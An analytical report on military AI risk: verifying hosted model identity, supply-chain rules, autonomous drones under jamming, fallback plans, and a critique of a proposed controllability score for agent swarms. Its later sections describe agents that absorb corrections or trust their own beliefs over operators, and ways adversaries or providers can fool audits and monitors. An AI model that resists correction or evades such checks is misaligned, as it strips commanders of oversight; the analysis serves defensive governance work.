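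| Cost of one audit | Under $0.16 for 200 requests, plus 2 to 8 minutes on a graphics processor | About $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, after preparation |

These are good results for such cheap tests. When Fang and colleagues audited 28 services on six commercial platforms, seven gave answers inconsistent with the model they advertised, which is reason to investigate but doesn't prove fraud. The tests raised no false alarms in 16 checks, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17 percent. Another 30 checks under other settings also produced no false alarms.

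An unannounced change between neighbouring versions is the case a brigade would most want to catch, and it seems to be the hardest to detect. In one setting, *API-TAIL* never detected that a previous release of the same model was answering 10 percent of the requests, even when the auditor doubled the number of requests to 400. When the old release answered 25 percent of 200 requests, *API-TAIL* detected the change 7 percent of the time. The same old release was much easier to detect when it came from a different provider. The method also requires the genuine weights, which most customers of closed models don't have.

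KBF works on closed models, but it relies on the supplier's official service as its reference. A force could record the model's answers on the day it approves the model and repeat the questions every week. This might reveal a change by the supplier itself, but Fang and colleagues designed the test to catch resellers, and a small update might not change the model's answers about obscure facts. They also acknowledge that a service that could recognise the audit questions perfectly could send them to the genuine model and everything else to a substitute.

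Both methods therefore work better against carelessness or ordinary cheating than against a capable adversary. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concluded that no software-only method reliably detects substitution by a determined provider. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) adds that many stronger methods need internal records or hardware access that hosted services do not offer. A force could obtain that access when it negotiates a contract over who controls updates. Until it has that access, it should treat the identity of a model on a supplier's servers as an unverified claim, and consider that uncertainty before using the model for decisions that could kill people.

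### What the rules require

US law requires protection against tampering but leaves the methods to the Pentagon. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI that the department acquires. The framework must cover supply-chain risks, including data poisoning, as well as tampering and model theft. It applies to weights, source code, training data and evaluation software. The Secretary must then put its practices into contract rules for companies that develop, deploy, store or host the AI, with the strictest requirements for the most capable systems.

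Signing, bills of materials and attestation would all fit under this section of the act, but it names none of them. The Secretary also has to weigh the security gained against the effect of slowing AI down, so a supplier could argue that attestation is too slow or expensive. The act sets no deadline for the framework. It required only a progress report to Congress within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. *Binders won’t stop bullets*, a Washington Examiner opinion column, noted that this date had passed and treated the content of the framework as the open question.

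*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the department 180 days to adopt an AI security policy. The policy has to address model tampering and supply chain attacks, and set standards for auditing and monitoring. A review of the department's existing practices was due to Congress by 31 August.

The Department of War's software instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), in force since 8 September, requires all software on the department's networks to have machine-readable evidence of its components, how it was built and how secure it is. The department must also maintain a bill of materials and a cryptographically verifiable chain of custody for the software the instruction covers. Officials must accept standard evidence from another part of the department instead of repeating the assessment, so many units could rely on one office's check of a model's files.

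The instruction requires a record of models, versions and datasets only when teams use them to write or test software. The broader rules on components could cover a model built into a program, if officials treat its weights as part of the software. But a bill of materials lists what a system should contain, so the brigade would still need attestation to know what its server had loaded that morning.

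The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) addresses the model more directly. It recommends integrity checks on models, a software bill of materials and a secure catalogue for storing approved models. It also advises teams to retest a model after fixing a security flaw in the system it runs on. However, the guide describes its contents as "tailoring guidance and best practices" and lets each part of the department choose how to meet the underlying requirements. It does not apply to systems already in operation, though it encourages their owners to use it when they make updates.

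In May 2025 the National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. This non-binding guidance recommends tracking where training data comes from, using hashes to detect changes in storage and transit, and signing trusted revisions. These measures would help the brigade protect the patrol reports that its contractor uses to adapt the model, but they would not catch documents poisoned before the contractor first hashed them. Congress has since told the National Security Agency to write further guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service.

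## Drones that continue after the link is jammed

A unit can verify a model without a communications link, but its commanders need the link to correct or stop the machine. The war in Ukraine offers the most evidence here, because both sides constantly jam each other's drones and have built drones that can finish an attack without a pilot. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that neither side had used AI drones at scale by early June 2025. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI guidance then spread through Ukraine's short-range drones during 2025 and its medium-range drones in 2026.

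These drones run small image-recognition models on cheap onboard computers, not frontier models. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose companies make some of the drones, calls the technology very different from the data-centre AI that powers Claude. But a headquarters that loses its cloud service, like a drone crew that loses its signal, faces the question of what the system may still do without the usual control.

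### How jamming cuts control and navigation

Ukraine's most common attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft whose pilot steers by watching live video from its camera. The pilot's commands and the video travel by radio, and many drones also use satellite signals to find their position. A jammer broadcasts powerful noise on the same frequencies and drowns out the real signals. A spoofer sends false satellite signals that make a drone miscalculate its position.

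*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two types of Russian jammer. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, while larger ones with their own generators cover much wider areas. A drone flying at 100 km/h crosses the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds, so a portable jammer cuts the link when the pilot has to steer most precisely. Hills and buildings also block radio, and Ukrainian jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones.

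### How onboard vision finishes the attack

In a typical attack with this software, known as last-mile guidance, the pilot and the drone divide the work as follows:

1. The pilot flies the drone by radio until the target appears on the video.
2. The pilot selects the target, and the software locks onto its image.
3. The software finds the same object in each new video frame and calculates how far off course the drone is.
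4. It corrects the course until the drone hits. It needs no radio or satellite signal for this.

NPR's reporters watched Azhnyuk's company, The Fourth Law, test such a drone outside Kyiv. The pilot selected a car that an employee was driving. After the monitor confirmed the lock, the pilot let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car. The software flies the last 500 metres, so the drone can lock on before it enters a portable jammer's radius. According to CSIS, a guidance kit from another company, ZIR System, locks on from 1 km away and can operate alone for up to 3 km.

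Longer flights without satellite navigation need additional software. A drone can estimate its movement from how the ground moves across its camera image, or compare the terrain with stored images.

A report reproduced by the AI Incident Database describes an attack with the Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. After Russian jamming stopped two ordinary drones, the crew sent a Bumblebee to the village of Borysivka. They checked its video against a digital map, agreed on a building and flipped a switch that handed control to the software. The drone lost its signal on the way down but completed the attack.

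### The evidence on effectiveness

CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. The estimate draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in the answer. It does not come from a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software.

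The size of the gain also depends on the pilot. CSIS reports elsewhere that highly skilled operators succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without such help. For them, a rate of 70 to 80 percent would be 1.4 to 2.7 times as high, a useful but much smaller gain. CSIS adds that a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine, but this is weak as separate confirmation because the success rates imply roughly the same numbers (a 10 to 20 percent rate means five to ten drones per hit).

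Success is also loosely defined, since Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius". This means the drone will probably hit the tank but may miss its weak points. None of these figures measures how often a drone struck the wrong object, which matters at least as much to a risk owner.

Reports from the front vary more. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) reported that developers claimed an 80 percent hit rate, while frontline commanders described mixed results. A Ukrainian pilot quoted in The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* said he could not have hit what appeared to be a tank about 20 km away without the guidance. Industry figures in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* acknowledge that the software often needs improvement and that its performance varies with battlefield conditions.

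The technology has since spread, and Axe says it has largely solved the jamming problem for Ukrainian crews. He describes medium-range drones striking Russian supply convoys relentlessly from the spring of 2026. Onboard guidance therefore almost certainly helps against jamming, but there is still no good public measurement of how much.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in southeastern Ukraine. One was Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that the drone had no human pilot. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators concluded that operators had programmed it to fly to the petrol station, and that it then selected its exact target itself, most likely the propane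 tanks. The drone hit a wall before reaching its target.

The investigators relied on several pieces of evidence, from this drone and from others that struck the city:

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras but no antennas | Nobody was steering by radio | Whether the drone chose a target or followed a fixed route |
| A group of about six drones, none transmitting | The same | The same |
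| An Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run AI models | The drone could process images on board | What the computer did in this attack |
| Stored images of terrain | It could navigate by landmarks | How it chose a target |
| Code for recognising propane tanks and other objects | It could look for a type of target | Whether it had picked out a particular tank before the crash |

The code is the strongest evidence that the drone could select a target. Officials could read it because the computer was not encrypted, but the public has only their description of it. A longer version of Kramer's article, translated in Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, acknowledges that a missing antenna proves little, since a drone can follow a preset route much as an aircraft's autopilot does. It argues that such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip. The chip therefore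 makes a simple autopilot less likely, but a drone might also need one just to compare the ground with its stored images.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, though the forensic team examined it, according to Kramer. The reporters photographed computers from two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed the model from those photographs. Russia has not publicly confirmed the finding (Outlook India, 2026), and most of the people who examined the evidence were Ukrainian officials and specialists. Their conclusion is plausible and fits the evidence, but the drone's choice of the propane tanks remains an inference.

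It is also unclear how much that choice contributed to the deaths. People had already sent an armed drone to a city petrol station, and it killed three bystanders because it flew into a wall. A preset drone or a human pilot could have made the same error. Local officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centres, so the software does not explain why the target was civilian.

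The missing antenna more clearly limited human authority, because the operators could not have called the drone back even if they had learned that people were standing beside the station. Every human decision about the attack came before the drone lost contact, and probably before it took off.

Ukraine has also tested drones that choose their own targets. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the drones targeted fuel depots and military equipment in tests in Russian-occupied Crimea and killed no civilians, though his claim comes from one side of the war.

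### What a drone should do when the link fails

Designers and commanders have five main choices for a drone that loses contact on its way to a target:

| Choice | Effect on human authority | Effect on the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Abort, by landing or crashing away from people | Nothing is attacked without a working link | Jamming defeats the attack and usually costs the drone |
| Return to the crew | The crew can decide again later | The attack fails, but the crew may get the drone back |
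| Wait for the link to recover | The decision stays with the crew | The attack may still succeed if the battery lasts and the target stays |
| Continue only against the approved target | A person's decision stands, but nobody can withdraw it | Success is likely if the software keeps its lock |
| Select a new target | A person has approved at most a type of target and an area | The drone is most likely to hit something, though perhaps the wrong thing |

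A drone that returns home when its link is jammed needs some way to navigate, and an enemy who follows it may find the crew. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes drones that return when jammed or fly on until satellite navigation recovers. Waiting in the air works best for reconnaissance drones, because a small attack drone has little battery to spare and is easy to shoot down while it circles.

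A force can lose many hits if its drones abort when the link is jammed. Suppose jamming cuts the link in 60 of every 100 attacks, always after the pilot has chosen a target, and a drone that continues hits 75 percent of the time. If every drone that loses its link aborts, the force loses 45 hits per 100 attacks. A commander might accept that loss beside a village but not over an empty tree line, so a single setting would not suit every mission.

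Most Ukrainian systems seem to follow the fourth option in the table. Ukraine has said that a human must make any decision to strike. UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module* describes a recent drone whose software highlights possible targets but starts homing only after the operator confirms the attack. The drone can then continue through jamming.

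The older a human's approval is when the drone reaches its target, the less human authority it preserves. At 100 km/h, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, and little will usually change at the target in that time. It takes nearly two minutes to cover 3 km and two hours to cover 200 km. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that if a drone flies 200 km on its own, a system error could make it a threat to friendly forces or civilians. A risk framework could therefore set a maximum age for an approval, after which the drone must abort or return.

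It also has to define "the approved target". If an approved lorry drives behind a barn and a lorry comes out the other side, the software may lock onto the second one even though it could be a different vehicle. This feature, automatic reacquisition, is useful when smoke or interference interrupts tracking, but after a long enough gap it amounts to choosing a new target. The crew could, for example, let the drone reacquire a target within two seconds and make it abort after that. Testers would have to check the limit with several similar vehicles in view.

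Azhnyuk argues that Ukraine will lose if Russia lets AI make decisions in attack and Ukraine refuses to do the same in defence, because human control takes minutes or longer. His argument is strongest for interceptors, which have seconds to hit an incoming drone with nobody aboard. Even for interceptors, Ukraine's defence ministry says an operator selects the target and gives the order, according to Outlook India. Speed is a much weaker reason to let an attack drone look for another lorry after it loses the first.

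Another reason not to let a drone select new targets when it loses its link is that the enemy could then end human control by switching on a jammer, possibly while the drone is above a town or near decoys. The current US directive does not clearly forbid such target selection, though it requires a weapon to stay within its commander's limits. If commanders want a drone to choose its own targets, they should approve that mode before launch, for a particular area and period, and test it as an autonomous weapon.

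### When a headquarters loses its model

The hypothetical brigade that uses a frontier model to list enemy vehicles in patrol reports might lose its cloud service to jamming, a cyberattack or a damaged cable. Its staff can wait for the service to return, switch to a smaller model on their own server, use simpler software, or read the reports themselves. Unlike a drone in flight, the brigade can usually stop for a few minutes without serious harm, but it can't wait for days if the reports keep coming.

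Daniels argues that decision-support tools could be especially useful in these conditions because they can help staff piece together fragmented information. He also warns that the technology is advancing faster than the rules on authority, the testing and the training that people need to trust it at the front. He recommends clarifying who holds authority over a system throughout its life, testing AI on battlefield conditions absent from its training, and getting users' feedback to industry faster. For the brigade, this means testing the fallback as thoroughly as the main model, using partly received reports and old maps.

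A smaller local model doesn't need the link, but it may miss more vehicles or make different mistakes, and its data will go out of date. If its answers appear on the same screen in the same format, officers may trust it as much as the frontier model. The screen should therefore show clearly which model is running, and officers should know the smaller model's error rate on their task.

Little public evidence shows how well local language models work in military use. In 2025, the military AI company EdgeRunner reported that its 20-billion-parameter model, designed to run on local hardware, matched or beat GPT-5 in most comparisons on questions about combat arms, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. This suggests that a small model adapted to a narrow field can compete with a much larger one. However, EdgeRunner wrote the tests for its own product, and a question-answering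 test is easier to arrange than one where the model must work through a brigade's messy reports under attack. No independent results from a field headquarters, or from the US Navy's planned shipboard models, appear to be public.

Simpler software may be enough for part of the job. A keyword search can find every report that contains the word "tank", and a standard form can turn a patrol's observations into map entries without a language model. The search will miss a tank that a soldier calls "a big tracked thing", but staff can predict this sort of failure more easily than a hallucination.

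A brigade with enough people can read its reports by hand, without a model. If it receives 600 reports a day and each takes four minutes to read and plot, the work takes 40 hours, or five people on eight-hour shifts. Two people could process only 240 reports, and someone would have to decide which 360 to leave. The commander should set those priorities before the service fails.

The staff also have to remember how to work without the software. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in as little as 30 minutes to a day, whereas manual flying once took extensive practice. This helps an army short of pilots, but a pilot who has learned only the automatic mode cannot take over when the software fails. Intelligence staff who have only ever edited a model's lists would have the same problem. Switching the model off once a month without warning would show how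 long the staff take to produce a usable map and how many vehicles they miss.

### PACE plans and failures that come together

Armed forces already use a PACE plan to organise backup communications. The letters stand for primary, alternate, contingency and emergency, which are four methods in order of preference. The plan also has to state when to move from one to the next. The brigade's plan might look like this:

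| Level | Method | When the staff switch to it | Limit on its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Frontier model in the government cloud | Normal operation | The usual approvals |
| Alternate | Another supplier's model in the same cloud | The first model fails or gives wrong answers to test questions | Only tasks on which it has passed tests |
| Contingency | Small model on the brigade's server | No answer from the cloud for two minutes | No target nominations without a second source |
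| Emergency | Staff with paper maps | The server fails or its answers look wrong | The most urgent reports first |

The limits tighten as the methods become less capable. Software could also reduce a system's permissions automatically, but staff would still need a plan for doing the work. The triggers cover wrong answers as well as lost service.

Having more backups helps less if they fail for the same reason. Suppose that, during an enemy attack, the primary method is unavailable 30 percent of the time, the alternate 40 percent and the contingency 20 percent. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three are down at once is

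0.30 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.024, or 2.4 percent.

But both cloud models need the same link. If the alternate always fails when the primary does, the chance that both are down is 30 percent, not 12. With the local model still failing independently, the chance of losing all three becomes

0.30 × 1 × 0.20 = 0.06, or 6 percent.

The brigade would therefore be without a model two and a half times as often as its planners expected. It would be without one the same 6 percent of the time if it had no alternate, because the second cloud model never works when the first is down. The second model could still be useful if the first gave wrong answers while the link was working, but it does not protect against jamming.

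In the worst case, the local model fails only when both cloud models are also down, and the chance of losing all three together is even higher, at 20 percent. This could happen if one generator powers both the server and the radio. A separate battery for the server might then help more than a contract with a third supplier.

Planners can find many of these shared dependencies by listing what each method needs, such as power, a link, a map database and trained people. Two models that use the same outdated database may give the same wrong answer, even if they come from different suppliers and run on different machines. An exercise can reveal dependencies the list missed. For example, staff might disconnect the cloud link and find that the local model also stops, because it checks its licence online. Tests of the model itself would not have shown this fault.

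## A proposed score for human control that reduces autonomy as it falls

A PACE plan only helps if somebody notices that a method has failed. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes software that would monitor for one kind of failure, the loss of human control over AI agents, and reduce the agents' freedom as control weakens. Its Agentic Military AI Governance Framework scores control from 0 to 1. NSPM-11 sets no pass mark for controllability, and a score like this could supply one. So far, the framework exists only as a workshop paper with one invented mission, and no field or simulation test of the score appears to be public.

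### Six failures and six measures

Sahoo is concerned with agents built on language models, which interpret orders, make plans and act over long periods. A drone that follows fixed waypoints cannot misread an instruction or find a way around a correction, but such an agent can. He describes six failures and pairs each with a measure, on which 1 means full control and 0 means none:

| Failure | What happens | Measure |
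|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an order differently from the person who gave it | *n*₁ = 1 − average distance between intended and actual meaning |
| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but changes little | *n*₂ = (actual change ÷ intended change) ÷ target, up to 1 |
| Belief resistance | The agent trusts its own evidence over the operator's judgement | *n*₃ = 1 − largest gap in confidence ÷ largest gap allowed |
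| Commitment irreversibility | Small permitted actions add up to something nobody can undo | *n*₄ = 1 − irreversibility used ÷ budget |
| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent goes out of date | *n*₅ = 1 − time since last synchronisation ÷ time allowed |
| Cascade severance | Agents treat each other's odd behaviour as a threat, and control of the group breaks down | *n*₆ = share of agents that respond and follow their last confirmed orders |

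If an operator tells a drone to spend 50 fewer minutes watching a bridge and it spends 20 fewer, the ratio of actual to intended change is 0.4. If the drone estimates a 90 percent chance that a lorry carries missiles and the operator estimates 30 percent, the gap in confidence is 0.6.

Measuring irreversibility takes more preparation. Each action has an irreversibility score, from 0 for looking something up in a database to 1 for transmitting permission to fire a weapon, and software adds up the scores as the agent works. The commander sets a budget for the mission, and an agent that uses it up must stop and ask for new authorisation. At checkpoints called synchronisations, the agent summarises its beliefs, plans and commitments, and the operator confirms them.

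The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six measures at any moment:

score = min(*n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃, *n*₄, *n*₅, *n*₆)

The reason for taking the lowest is that an average can hide a serious failure. If five measures stood at 1 and the sixth at 0, the average would be 0.83, which is in the top band of the scale:

| Score | Level | What the agents may do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal operations | Continue the mission |
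| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated monitoring | Continue, with more frequent checkpoints |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted autonomy | Take reversible actions only; the budget is frozen |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal autonomy | Protect themselves and hold position; anything else needs explicit authorisation |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Return to base, hold position or power down, as decided beforehand |

Software outside the agent enforces these levels, for instance by removing the agent's tools, so the agent can't reason its way around them. The force must also investigate afterwards whenever the score falls below 0.6.

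### The eight-drone mission

In the paper's example, eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing. Each has an irreversibility budget of 5.0, and checkpoints come every 15 minutes. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds in false sensor data that suggests a valuable target nearby, and three drones accept it. The commander gets an alert and, at minute 28, orders the drones to disregard the target. Two comply, but the third acknowledges the order and moves only 40 percent of its sensor time elsewhere. The software then restricts all eight drones to reversible actions.

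At minute 33, the commander resets that drone's beliefs about the target to neutral, and the drone rebuilds them from sources the operator has verified. The mission returns to normal after a scheduled checkpoint at minute 45.

| Minute | Meaning | Correction | Belief | Budget | Synchronisation | Swarm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
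| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 45 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.86 |

The example shows how the parts should fit together, but it isn't evidence that they work, because Sahoo chose every value and some contradict his own formulas.

### Where the figures fail

The score can reach 0.86 at minute 45 only if every measure is at least 0.86. But twelve minutes earlier the budget measure stood at 0.71, with 1.45 of the 5.0 used. Past actions stay in the total, so this measure can't rise unless the budget is raised. A measure of 0.86 would require total use of only 0.70, or a budget of about 10.4. An appendix lets commanders replenish a budget, but the scenario doesn't mention any replenishment. Without it, the final score is at most 0.71 and the drones stay under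 elevated monitoring.

A larger budget raises the score without giving anyone more control. The drone has done the same things, but it may now do more before it needs human approval. A commander who finds the restrictions inconvenient could avoid many of them by setting a large budget or a long time limit at the start. Two units' scores are therefore comparable only if both use the same limits. This complicates Sahoo's suggestion that states publish aggregate scores and use standard measures to verify treaties.

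The drones can't use most of their budget. Once a drone has used more than 40 percent, the measure falls below 0.6 and the software freezes the rest until a replenishment raises the measure again. The commander's dashboard has a separate alert for this measure at 0.3, but a drone with a budget of 5.0 would never trigger it, because the drone would lose the right to take irreversible actions first.

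The target used in the correction measure seems to change partway through. At the start and at minute 33, the measure equals the raw ratio of actual to intended change, so the target must be 1.0. At minute 28, a ratio of 0.4 becomes 0.67, which requires a target of 0.6. The target may depend on the size of the correction, since the paper sets minimum ratios of 0.6 for moderate corrections and 0.9 for large ones, but it never gives a minimum of 1.0. With a target of 1.0 throughout, the score at minute 28 would have been 0.40, on the boundary of minimal autonomy. With a target of 0.6, a drone that ignored 40% of every correction would get full marks on this measure.

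Sahoo attributes the fall to 0.58 to the drone that only partly obeyed, but 0.58 is the value of the belief measure. Sahoo also claims that the score captured the compound effect of the two problems. It couldn't, because the score is the minimum of the measures and would still have been 0.58 with the correction measure at 1. A force that wants simultaneous problems to count for more needs an extra rule, such as dropping one level whenever two measures are below their alert thresholds. The swarm measure also looks wrong. One drone in eight was not following its orders, so the measure should have been at most 0.88, though this would not have changed the score.

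These errors are easy to repair. A harder problem is that the belief measure compares the agent with the operator, not with the truth. If both rely on the same outdated record, the gap is zero. The analyst who believed a chatbot's claim about a Chinese ship's cargo would have produced a high value. If the drone is right and the operator is wrong, the value falls, and a reset then erases correct information. The paper accepts this because authority should rest with the operator by default. That is a sound rule about authority, but it means a risk owner can't take a score of 0.9 as a sign that a target is valid.

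Some of the measures would also be difficult to take during a mission. To measure how an agent interprets orders, a panel of operators writes down what each test instruction means, and evaluators compare the agent's behaviour with those meanings. The paper describes this as a test before deployment, yet the value changes from minute to minute in its scenario. The belief measure requires an operator to state a confidence level for every important question. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibration against real performance and that the workload on operators needs study.

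### What jamming does to the score

The enemy in the scenario sends false data but never jams the link. If *s* is the number of minutes since the last synchronisation and *L* is the number allowed, the score can be no higher than

1 − *s*/*L*.

With a limit of 60 minutes, the score falls below 0.8 after 12 minutes without contact, below 0.6 after 24, below 0.4 after 36 and below 0.2 after 48, however good the other five measures are. An enemy can therefore force all eight drones into the safe state by running a jammer for 48 minutes, without deceiving any of them.

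Sahoo does not state the limit. If the drones last synchronised at the 15-minute checkpoint, his values imply a limit of about 53 minutes at one point and 65 at another, so 60 minutes is a reasonable guess.

Two of his other rules could take effect sooner. An agent that misses a checkpoint may take only reversible actions until it synchronises again. With 15-minute checkpoints, this restriction would begin no more than 15 minutes into the jamming. The swarm measure counts only agents that respond, so if no drone can respond, it drops to 0 and the safe state follows almost immediately. He probably did not intend this, but the formula makes no exception for a jammed link.

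Each drone also needs its own copy of the software, because a program at headquarters can't send a restriction through a jammed link. That copy can track the drone's clock and budget, but without contact it can't detect what the operator now believes or whether the other drones are obeying. The score would then measure little more than elapsed time.

The paper does warn about "denial-of-governance", in which an enemy makes agents less useful by attacking the measures. Its examples include injecting strange data and faking evidence that a good sensor is compromised, but not jamming, which needs much less knowledge of the system. One suggested defence is to vary the thresholds at random within an approved range and keep them secret. This would hardly help against a jammer, because the enemy would only have to leave it on. If the threshold for the safe state could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25,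 the drones would still stop after 45 to 51 minutes.

### Setting the time limit

A longer limit makes jamming less effective but lets agents act for longer on old orders. The last column below assumes a drone flying at 100 km/h:

| Time allowed (minutes) | Below 0.8 | Below 0.6 | Below 0.4 | Below 0.2 (safe state) | Distance flown by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 27 km |
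| 60 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 | 80 km |
| 75 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 100 km |
| 180 | 36 | 72 | 108 | 144 | 240 km |

The limit also determines how often people must check in. With checkpoints every 15 minutes and a 60-minute limit, the score falls to 0.75 just before each checkpoint, which triggers elevated monitoring even on a faultless mission. To keep the score above 0.8, the limit must be more than five times the interval between checkpoints, which here means over 75 minutes. The safe state then can't begin until more than an hour after the last contact. A commander who wanted the drones to stop after 16 minutes would need a 20-minute limit and a checkpoint at least every four minutes. If each of the eight drones sent its own summary, someone would have to confirm one every 30 seconds.

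Surveillance and attack seem to need different limits on time without contact. A drone photographing a riverbank does little harm in an hour without contact, so harmless actions could have a long limit. Irreversible actions could follow the maximum approval age suggested for jammed attack drones. Jamming would then stop new attacks quickly without grounding the whole formation. Harmless actions still need some limit, because nobody can correct a drone that accepted false data before it lost contact.

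*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) objects to the word "control" because armed forces delegate to subordinate commanders, who have some autonomy. On this view, a unit out of contact is still under command if it follows the orders it received, so losing contact is less of a concern. The comparison is useful for planning, since a commander can decide before launch what a drone may do alone. But a lieutenant who loses radio contact can recognise that the orders no longer fit the situation, and is accountable for what happens next. A drone cannot be held accountable, so someone else must accept that risk beforehand.

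The force also has to decide when to restore the agents' autonomy. In the scenario, the software relaxes some restrictions only five minutes after imposing them, as soon as the score passes 0.6. A score that hovered around that value could switch the drones between levels every few minutes. For the same reason, an article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, argues that "Restoration needs a rule too." *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) studies such a rule in simulation. Authority falls at once after a sharp drop in the score but rises only after several consecutive readings clear the threshold by a margin. An enemy could exploit this rule through jamming too. If drones needed three confirmed checkpoints in a row to leave restricted autonomy, blocking every third one could keep them there indefinitely.

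### Making authority a condition of each action

Burak Oktenli, who researches the governance of autonomous systems, takes a different approach in a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. He would not grade control as a whole. Before each important action, a mechanism outside the model would check whether the system has permission to take it. His design has three parts:

- The check sits outside the AI, ideally anchored in separate hardware, so that an enemy who deceives the model can't talk it into granting itself permission.
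- Before a high-stakes action the system waits for a fixed period. If authorisation doesn't arrive in that time, it aborts.
- The need for human approval depends on the target. A system might move or collect data by itself, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would require a person to say yes.

Oktenli's rule is stricter than the score for strikes. Under Sahoo's levels, an armed agent that had just lost contact could still use its irreversibility budget until it missed a checkpoint. Under Oktenli's rule, it could not carry out a strike that needs human approval, because the approval could not reach it. That protects human authority, but it also means jamming can stop the attack. The article doesn't address what happens when a person approved a target shortly before the link failed.

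An external check also depends on accurate information. If it judges a target's sensitivity from the same sensor feed or database as the model, an enemy who corrupts that source deceives both. Oktenli warns that a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm, but his three parts mostly judge actions one at a time. The irreversibility budget handles this better, since 20 actions that each score 0.1 would use up 2.0 of a drone's budget of 5.0. But it misses harm from steps that score 0, such as database queries that together reveal a secret.

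The check is reliable only if it comes immediately before the action. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent whose approved order is waiting in a queue when new evidence leads to a lower trading limit. A system that checks only at approval would still place the order. His design numbers each version of the agent's authority and rejects any action approved under an old number. He tested it only in simulated trading, but approval for a strike could also become outdated before the strike is carried out.

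### Synthesized command and control

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that last-moment approval of a strike comes too late, because by then an AI may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving the approver few real choices. They propose building the commander's intent into the software beforehand so that it guides every automated decision.

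The paper describes an agent's behaviour as a mixture of slow and fast components. The mission's purpose and the rules of engagement change slowly, while reactions to local events change fast. A weighting function strengthens or weakens each component, much as an equaliser adjusts low and high notes. In the river mission, "watch the crossing" would be slow and "turn to follow that lorry" would be fast, so a commander worried about decoys could weaken the fast reactions.

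The analogy doesn't explain how to convert an order into weights. A ban on attacking hospitals has nothing to do with how quickly behaviour changes, and it must hold completely. The article promises "structured constraints", which could include such a ban, but gives no example. It reports no test, and its notation is inconsistent because the same symbol stands for the system's actual behaviour in the text and for supervisory constraints in the figure's caption.

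An earlier version, *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), kept a larger role for people during operations. It called for mandatory human checkpoints at defined thresholds, outputs that people can understand, and decision logs that others can audit. These would be easier to test than a weighting function and could work alongside a score.

The proposals differ most clearly when the link fails:

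| | Sahoo's score | Oktenli's check | Synthesized command, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance drone | Loses freedom in steps, then enters the safe state | May continue low-stakes work | Continues within its built-in guidance |
| Armed drone about to strike | May act until it misses a checkpoint or the score falls below 0.6 | Aborts if the strike needs human approval | May strike if its built-in guidance allows it |
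| What the enemy gains by jamming | The whole mission, eventually | Any strike still waiting for approval | The commander can no longer change the guidance |

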